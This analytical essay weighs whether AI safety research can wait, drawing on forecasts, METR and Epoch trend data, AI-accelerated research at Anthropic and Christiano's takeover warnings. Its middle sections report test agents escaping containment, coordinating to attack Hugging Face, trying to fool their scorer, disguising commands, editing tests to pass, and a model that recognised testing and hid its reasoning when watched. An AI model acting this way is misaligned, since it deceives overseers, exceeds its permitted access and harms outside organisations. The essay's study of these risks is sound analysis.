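Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do direct research early even if AI will probably arrive late. If AI arrives soon, only the few people already working on safety can help, whereas a late arrival would give many people decades to work on it. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher then adds ten times as much to that chance among 100 colleagues as among 1,000.

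He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"):

Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's soon work ÷ relevance of today's later work) × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon)

Relevance measures how well today's work fits the problem that people will eventually face. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so an extra hour spent on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

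Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work tomorrow and the total grows exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much effort each scenario has received so far. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

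The result depends heavily on the estimates used. If the lowest estimate of every ratio replaces the median in the first calculation, work done soon is worth about an eighth as much as later work, and with the highest estimates it is worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt's qualitative point is more secure, and it explains how early work can be valuable without the lumpy progress that Hanson considers necessary. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would neglect the early scenario because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

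His "soon" period runs to 2035. The median forecasts of Metaculus and Kokotajlo now fall within it, which means many forecasters consider the early scenario more likely. Ord has moved in the same direction. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

### Did early safety research need concrete designs?

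Hanson's most practical premise is that nobody can do much about a system's faults before they have a design to examine. Engineers planning a nuclear power station imagine many accidents that never happen, but they do so by going through a particular design, one pipe or strut at a time, and considering how each part could fail. He thinks an abstract description of "advanced AI" gives researchers little to check.

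Safety researchers have now worked long enough to test this. One of their best-known early papers is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and colleagues. They wanted to train an AI to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict the person's choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do backflips.

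Chatbots like today's did not exist in 2017. In 2022, OpenAI used the same method, learning from human preferences, to train its language models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, also learned from human preferences.

Early work on primitive systems therefore carried over to much more powerful ones. This is a partial counterexample to Amodei's own later view that even the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. But the researchers did have something concrete to work on, if only a simulated robot, and in that respect their success is consistent with Hanson's view.

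It is less clear that the method reduced long-term risk. It made chatbots much easier to sell, which probably sped up the whole industry. Companies also badly needed a way to make their models follow instructions, so they might well have invented the method within a few years anyway, which is one of the ways Ord said early work can lose its value. A model that has learned to produce what people approve of is also harder to trust once its work is too difficult for people to judge.

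The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked more abstractly, and for much of the 2010s its researchers studied ideal reasoners mathematically. They asked, for example, how an agent should decide when others can predict its decision, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Some of the results are admired as mathematics, but they have had little visible effect on how companies train or test models. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

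Defenders of this work can say that it clarified what might go wrong and drew talented people into the field. Hanson himself said that AI risk researchers had pushed decision theory in directions others had ignored, and that this was interesting enough intellectually that it might justify having a hundred people work on it, whether or not it helped with AI.

People also developed the story of AI doom without a particular AI design in mind. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that roughly the first two thirds of the book tell a story that circulated mostly between 2005 and 2008, on blogs and in white papers. The argument may have changed so little because it is right, or because its defenders have paid too little attention to the systems engineers have built since.

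Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they support a weaker premise than Hanson's. Safety research seems to go better when researchers have a real system to experiment on, even if it isn't the one that will eventually be dangerous. In 2026 that is hardly a reason to wait, because frontier models are real systems and some already misbehave. Hanson said in 2019 that it was a fine time to work on "actual, concrete problems" in front of people, such as hackers and deepfakes. Agents that attack an outside company during a test seem to be a problem of this kind.

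### Attention for present harms

Even useful research takes money and attention from something else. Hanson thinks AI risk research mainly takes them from the study of other possible futures. He would have people study many scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme ones, and he imagined a book with one chapter in twenty on AI risk. He also feared that years of premature alarm would make the public ignore a later, correct warning.

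Other critics would rather focus on the harms AI already causes. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence statement on extinction the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They said that a "rogue human" with AI's help was likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner, and that AI was already causing harm and seemed sure to worsen inequality. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling today's.

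They also challenged the signatories to be consistent. They argued that if existing models or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once, and that if the danger depended on a future scientific advance, present harms should come first. This was a forceful objection in 2023. Since then, groups such as Irreplaceable have accepted the first half of this argument and now campaign to halt frontier development. Amodei has not, although he believes the danger may be less than a year away.

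Brookings made a similar case in 2025, focusing on limited research budgets. It objected mainly to making extinction the first priority of policy, and repeated a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about existential risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But it said that research on misaligned models "can and should continue", because studying today's failures might help researchers understand more dangerous ones.

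These critics are right that present harms are urgent. If a biased hiring system turns people away this year, a rule adopted next year won't help them, so each year of delay does definite harm. But delay can also do damage when the harm is distant, as with the sea barrier, and acting too late to prevent any of a future harm may be far worse than letting a present one continue for another year. Which loss is greater depends on the step being delayed and on the forecast.

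In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that worry about extinction crowds out concern for present harms. They ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments provide little evidence about competition for research budgets or legislators' time, which are limited.

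Some steps address both present harms and future risks. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce existing harms and can take on new ones as people learn more. An agency with the staff and legal powers to inspect AI companies would take years to set up, but it could investigate discriminatory products at first and dangerous training runs later.

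## Gradual progress and gradual learning

People who expect institutions to grow along with the technology usually say that AI is gradual, meaning both that it improves in small steps and that society learns about its dangers at about the same rate. The first claim can be true while the second is false. For example, Americans bought more cigarettes almost every year from about 1900, but lung cancer takes decades to develop, and researchers did not publish the first large studies linking it to smoking until 1950. By then more than 40% of American adults smoked.

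### Smooth, slow, visible and correctable

Even the claim about small steps is vague. Progress is smooth if it comes in many small steps, and slow if people have time to respond between stages. It is visible if they can see it as it happens, and correctable if they can repair the damage afterwards. Progress can have any one of these properties without the other three.

A new virus can spread smoothly and still be fast, hidden and impossible to reverse. Infections can double every few days while nobody has a test for the virus, and it can reach every continent before doctors understand it. Two plates of the earth's crust move past each other by a few centimetres a year on average, but much of that movement can come in earthquakes centuries apart. Between earthquakes, strain builds up unseen, and engineers cannot release it.

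A dam bursts all at once, and everyone in the valley can see it, but nobody can put the water back. A bank's faulty software update may start miscalculating the interest on every account overnight, and customers may not notice for months, but the bank can correct the error completely by recalculating the interest and paying refunds.

Waiting for trouble and then fixing it depends mostly on the trouble being visible and correctable. Hanson's premise about lumpiness concerns only how smooth progress is. Smooth progress helps if each step is a fair preview of the next, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is looking or that they can act before the next step arrives.

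### The measured trends

METR gives AI models tasks and measures how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

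The horizon rose fast, though without any huge leap. In January, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates show growth that is a little slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

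At one doubling every four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. Over the four years it might take to pass a law and set up its agency, the horizon would grow about 4,000-fold. At the older rate of one doubling about every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since trends like this often change, but they show that smooth progress does not guarantee enough time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws the same conclusion from a still faster scenario, in which people would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

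METR's measurements have also reached a ceiling. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. It calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Progress may have continued just as smoothly after that, but these measurements could no longer track it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score, has no such ceiling yet. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models and about 16 points a year between the last two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, and the rise has been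 fairly steady since then.

That is closer to what Hanson expects than to Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff. It also doesn't obviously fit Amodei's claim of a drastic acceleration since the summer, although the index may be too coarse to show a change that recent. METR's November finding about Anthropic's models is more direct evidence for his claim.

Both measures describe what models can do on tests. They don't measure how models behave without exact instructions, and an average can rise steadily even when behaviour changes abruptly.

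### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Learning by doing means finding out about a technology's effects by building and using more of it. Learning by waiting means finding out about them as time passes, without scaling the technology up. The names can be confusing because people who want to wait before regulating AI usually want companies to keep building it, which means they are relying on learning by doing. A pause in training larger models would instead mean learning by waiting.

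People can learn some things about AI only by using it. Nobody could have worked out from first principles what criminals would do with chatbots, which tasks businesses would hand over to agents, or how a thousand agents would behave if they found a way to talk to one another. But people who learn through use may discover a danger by encountering it. Contained tests reduce that risk, provided the containment holds.

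Time will help answer other questions more than a bigger model would. Researchers can study the inside of an existing, unchanged model for years. Teachers will learn what chatbots do to children's writing only as those children grow up, and other states can watch whether California's disclosure law works. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while researchers kept studying the current ones and businesses kept finding new uses for them.

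How much researchers gain from each kind of learning depends on the models available at the time, which is why Amodei judged a pause differently in 2023 and 2026. But studying today's models for longer cannot directly show how a much more capable model would behave.

The hardest question is whether an AI system more capable than its supervisors will keep doing what they intend. Companies can find out by building one, but if it does not, they may learn this too late to act on it.

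### Irving's argument

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that researches alignment. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the number, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several of the most basic disagreements about AI are still open.

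He argues that people cannot expect to settle those disagreements until it is too late to change course. He also thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He therefore believes they have to act while they still disagree, and that the time to pause AI development is now.

The argument depends on the claim that the answers will come too late. Irving explained this claim more fully in an interview with Tom Reed, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026). While a model is less capable than people, they can usually judge its work and correct its mistakes. Once models surpass people, they will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. Irving expects this change to be sharp and calls it a phase shift, and all the evidence companies have comes from before it.

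Irving has seen good behaviour fail to carry over from one kind of work to another. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained mainly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. Its developers then also trained it on some poetry. It remained inoffensive on factual questions but would readily write horrible racist poems. Irving considers the move to superintelligence a much bigger change of domain than the move from factual questions to poetry.

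He adds that a failure in alignment may be harder to recover from than a failure in capability. If an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but they may not get another try if it produces a very capable model with the wrong aims.

An optimist can instead read the Sparrow story as an example of learning by doing working as intended, since the developers added a new skill, saw that it had gone wrong and knew what to fix. But they could see the fault because anyone can recognise a racist poem, whereas Irving is worried about work that people can no longer judge.

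The best reply is that researchers can learn something about supervising AI more capable than people before AI surpasses people overall. Models are already better than most people at some things and worse at others, so researchers can study what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, in place of the human supervisor and trained GPT-4 on its often mistaken answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed far better than the small model and came close to the level of GPT-3.5. It did less well at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

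The experiment is only partly reassuring, because a small model's mistakes may not resemble human ones and GPT-4 had no apparent aim of its own. Still, it provided evidence about the question that Irving says existing data cannot address. He evidently thinks more such evidence is possible, because Resolution plans to use scaled-down experiments and mathematics to study the problems that arise above human level.

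So people can probably learn part of the answer in time, though not enough to be sure. This doesn't undermine Irving's conclusion that they shouldn't wait for every disagreement to be settled, but it does weaken the argument from that conclusion to a pause now. Someone could agree that people will never be certain in time and still wait a year for a particular experiment, if it was likely to show which precautions work.

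The argument also depends on a forecast, because the same doubts about superhuman systems existed in 2016, when few people would have stopped AI research because of them. Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years. He admits that it could take 10 to 20 years, and says he hopes it will.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Hanson assumes that trouble will appear while people can still correct it. The incidents of 2026 are the best available test of that premise, and the most serious was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

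OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It told each agent to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and organised themselves into teams. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face's systems.

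*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what Cotra had got wrong before she helped investigate the attack with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. She had assumed that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a method that gave them the answer to any task. They believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

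Individual agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. By its own account, OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It admitted this publicly the next day, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported.

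According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that people had already warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, because models in earlier tests had escaped their environments and attempted real damage.

OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, so up to three months passed before the public heard of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

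Several things did change. METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and all three published their findings on 26 August. However, Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

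On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and that week it paused training of its latest models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press connected the pause with other incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in testing.

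Events fit the first half of Hanson's premise well. Serious trouble appeared while it was still survivable, and nobody has reported deaths or lasting damage. Events fit the second half less well, because OpenAI didn't act in time on warnings it had, and two months after the attack an agent again escaped onto the internet. In September, though, OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the escape within days.

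### Engineering fault or small takeover?

Many security specialists did not find the attack mysterious. In their view, OpenAI had given a very capable program a goal and contained it poorly. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of a company that sells security for AI agents, told The Stack that the test environment had an outside connection that the tests did not need.

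Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who said that OpenAI assessed the risk once, at the start, but should have reassessed it each time the agents gained a new tool or ability. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the way OpenAI ran the test and warns against exaggerating what its agents achieved. Addressing these criticisms requires practices that engineers already know, such as proper isolation, continuous monitoring and giving someone the authority to stop a test.

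Cotra thinks the incident was far more alarming. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and recruit each new model into it. She expects frontier agents to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and she worries that the next ones might hide better, leaving no equally clear warning.

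Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human preferences and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached a similar view. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The two main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not seek full control. He traces the behaviour to training that rewards high scores. Penalising cheating sometimes stops it but sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

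Cotra's 50% is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. A reader of her post suggested a simpler description, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found that messages and concealment helped. That may well be accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, because people who fear a takeover have long argued that an AI could cause a disaster while single-mindedly pursuing an ordinary goal, without malice.

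The two readings are partly about different things. The engineers explain how the agents got out, while Cotra and Christiano are more concerned with why the agents tried. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, so the engineers are right about what OpenAI should have done first. But companies sell agents to work on the open internet, where companies cannot isolate them and safety depends on what the agents try to do.

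The escape in September could mean that the usual precautions aren't enough, or only that OpenAI was slow to apply them everywhere, as companies often are after a security breach. Later models would be better evidence. If they cheat less after developers change their training, even where cheating would be easy, the engineers' confidence will look justified.

That evidence may be hard to collect. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that someone was testing it, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

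The attack also weakens the argument that smooth progress will provide early warning. OpenAI's models had been improving fairly steadily, yet an experienced investigator had badly misjudged what they were doing.

### AI as a normal technology

Another argument that there is time to act is based on the wider economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform the world as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. Narayanan is one of the critics who asked in 2023 why extinction should take priority over present harms.

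"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. An invention changes the world mainly through diffusion, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change their habits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors.

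Slow diffusion would give people time to learn. A hospital that tries an AI system on one ward finds the system's faults before the whole health service depends on it, and a company whose products keep failing loses customers or its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone would hand great power to a system that had not proved itself on smaller jobs. They regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem, though an important one. They advise governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure and to avoid drastic measures against one imagined future.

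The thesis that AI is a normal technology concerns what happens after a model is built, so the rapid laboratory progress that METR and Epoch AI measure could continue for years without contradicting it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

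Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project challenged that part of the thesis in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, and that doctors, for instance, had begun to consult chatbots without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. Their own scenario, *AI 2027*, doesn't depend on rapid adoption across the economy in its early stages. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research inside a single company, which has every reason to use its own models at once, and the dangerous systems exist before most of the world has adapted to the previous ones.

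The July attack supports that reply, because the agents were in a test and the harm came before anyone had tried a new product on one ward or in one factory. Slow diffusion may still protect people from the worst outcome. In Cotra's account of a takeover, AI systems seize hard power only after governments and militaries depend on them, so an army that takes 20 years to adopt AI would delay that step a good deal.

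The two sides agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint article in Asterisk in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is likely soon.

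Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view in 2026, but Narayanan has been more explicit about its limits. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he repeated that the effects would take decades rather than months or years. In May the two published an essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, which their *At a glance* lists with the subtitle "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

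In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct unless and until a discontinuity occurred, and he named AI improving itself as a possible one. He wanted researchers to take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

After Anthropic published a chart in September showing how much of its research its models now led, Narayanan argued that even complete automation of separate tasks would not bring an intelligence explosion. He noted that many software teams already let AI write almost all their code, yet they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects that in research, too, AI will do whatever people can specify, while people do the work in between that is hard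 to specify.

Narayanan thinks that human bottleneck is also good for safety, because it gives people regular points at which to oversee the work. A fully closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, could remove those points. He thinks regulating such a loop would be more important and more practical than limiting computing power or superintelligence itself.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes two parts of each main claim about superintelligence, a view about the direction of AI and a view about its speed and scale. Narayanan concedes that the direction could eventually lead to a closed loop, but he doubts that the technology is moving as fast as the AI Futures Project believes.

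His concession means that the case for gradual adjustment holds only as long as people remain in the loop. Society therefore needs a way to find out when they are about to leave it, and a rule against removing them from it would have to be in force before then. One of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself with no people involved as early as 2027.

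## How delay could reduce what safety work can achieve

Waiting could leave safety researchers with too little time. If AI starts improving itself in 2027, those who planned for a decade of work will have had only a year or so. They could also lose years that hiring more people later can't make up for, and companies could become harder to restrain and models harder to study.

### Research that has to happen in order

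Learning from human preferences is an example of what Ord calls serial depth, because each stage built on the one before. In 2017 Christiano's team used the method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, and in 2019 OpenAI researchers tried it on language models. Those models summarised articles mostly by copying sentences from them, which the people judging the summaries tended to reward. Another OpenAI team worked more closely with the judges in 2020 and got much better summaries. In 2022 the company extended the method to train models to follow instructions of all kinds.

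Suppose a safety method takes five year-long stages to develop, and dangerous AI is six years away. Researchers who start now would finish with a year to spare. If they start in two years, they would complete only four stages, and the method may be useless without the fifth. Ten times as many researchers could try ten times as many ideas at each stage, which would make each stage more likely to succeed but not necessarily shorter.

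It is unclear how much safety research is like this. Researchers spent part of the five years between the robot and the chatbots waiting for better language models. A well-funded team that started in 2020 could have read the earlier papers, skipped the robot and perhaps caught up within a year or two. Losing that year or two would still be serious if dangerous AI is six years away, but minor if it is thirty years away.

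Mathematical research may be harder to do in less time. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. He put the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Delay greatly harms such a project if its main problem is lack of time, but hardly at all if the mathematics would never have worked.

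### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could bring dangerous AI sooner even if nobody decides to hurry.

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research and development that its own models lead under human supervision. In September 2026, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The share is also a poor measure of speed, because a team can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still spend most of its time waiting for the rest. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

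Also in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues considered whether AI could speed up the research that improves it enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for this.

A feedback loop can speed up research a good deal without sustaining itself. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster, the improvements that follow add another 25% of the original speed, the next ones add 12.5%, and so on. The pace levels off near double the original. If each gain instead produced a larger one, the pace would keep rising until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. Cunningham and colleagues in effect placed AI research in 2026 in the first category, where each gain leads to a smaller one.

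Two months later, METR published more direct evidence. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

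METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. Most of AI's help came from models assisting human researchers, and METR judged that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR's figure is higher than earlier ones partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

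Anthropic's public account in August was also more reassuring than its private report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

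Staff gave far higher estimates. Those using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, among other faults.

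The 12-fold and twofold figures could both be roughly right. If AI sped up 55% of the company's work 12-fold and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. The other 45% would then take up most of the time, so further gains would depend on automating that part too.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's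 judgement about a single company. The index may also exaggerate the gain, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Even a single doubling of the pace of AI progress would matter. Suppose that in October 2025 someone expected dangerous AI after four more years of progress at the old pace. If the whole industry had moved twice as fast since then, the date would shift from October 2029 to October 2027. Any safety project planned to finish in 2028 would be too late, even though its researchers had correctly estimated how much progress AI still needed.

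METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The acceleration could therefore weaken or strengthen. If METR is right, there is already less time left for safety work, but the acceleration is not strong enough to show that a runaway process has begun.

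### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano makes the fullest case that very little time remains. He gave three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, as part of a series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). He had led safety work at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In the lectures, he spoke for himself, not for OpenAI.

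He began with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

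In his first lecture, he explained why AI might attempt this, using the cheating and the Hugging Face attack already described. In the second, he argued that AI might soon be strong enough to succeed, with advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He relied heavily on the speed of recent progress.

Christiano's first piece of evidence was a Center for AI Safety benchmark built from freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. AI systems had completed under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and he put the current figure at around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His second was mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more progress in October than people had in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, the field that produces AI. His third was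 METR's report on Anthropic, which had changed his mind about how fast things could go.

The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but limited. A mathematician can test an idea without a data centre, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, while machine learning researchers often have to run expensive experiments and argue about what the results mean. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano acknowledged that the field was messier and had more computing bottlenecks, but said it also got far more attention and money. He accepted that progress must slow eventually, but saw "really no evidence" that it would in the next four years. If the progress since 2018 continued that long, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

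Christiano gave several probabilities for different events that autumn. Some come from the lectures and others from his interview in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year | None stated (September) | 4% | Infobae |
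| Catastrophic loss of control within three years | None stated (September) | 15% | Infobae |
| Loss of control within one year | None stated (November) | Nearer 10% than 1% | thezvi |
| Loss of control within one year | Developers go at full speed | Well over 10% | thezvi |
| Superintelligence within one year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 | Patel |
| AI takeover, no date given | Developers take the fastest and easiest route | About 1 in 2 | Christiano and Wiblin |

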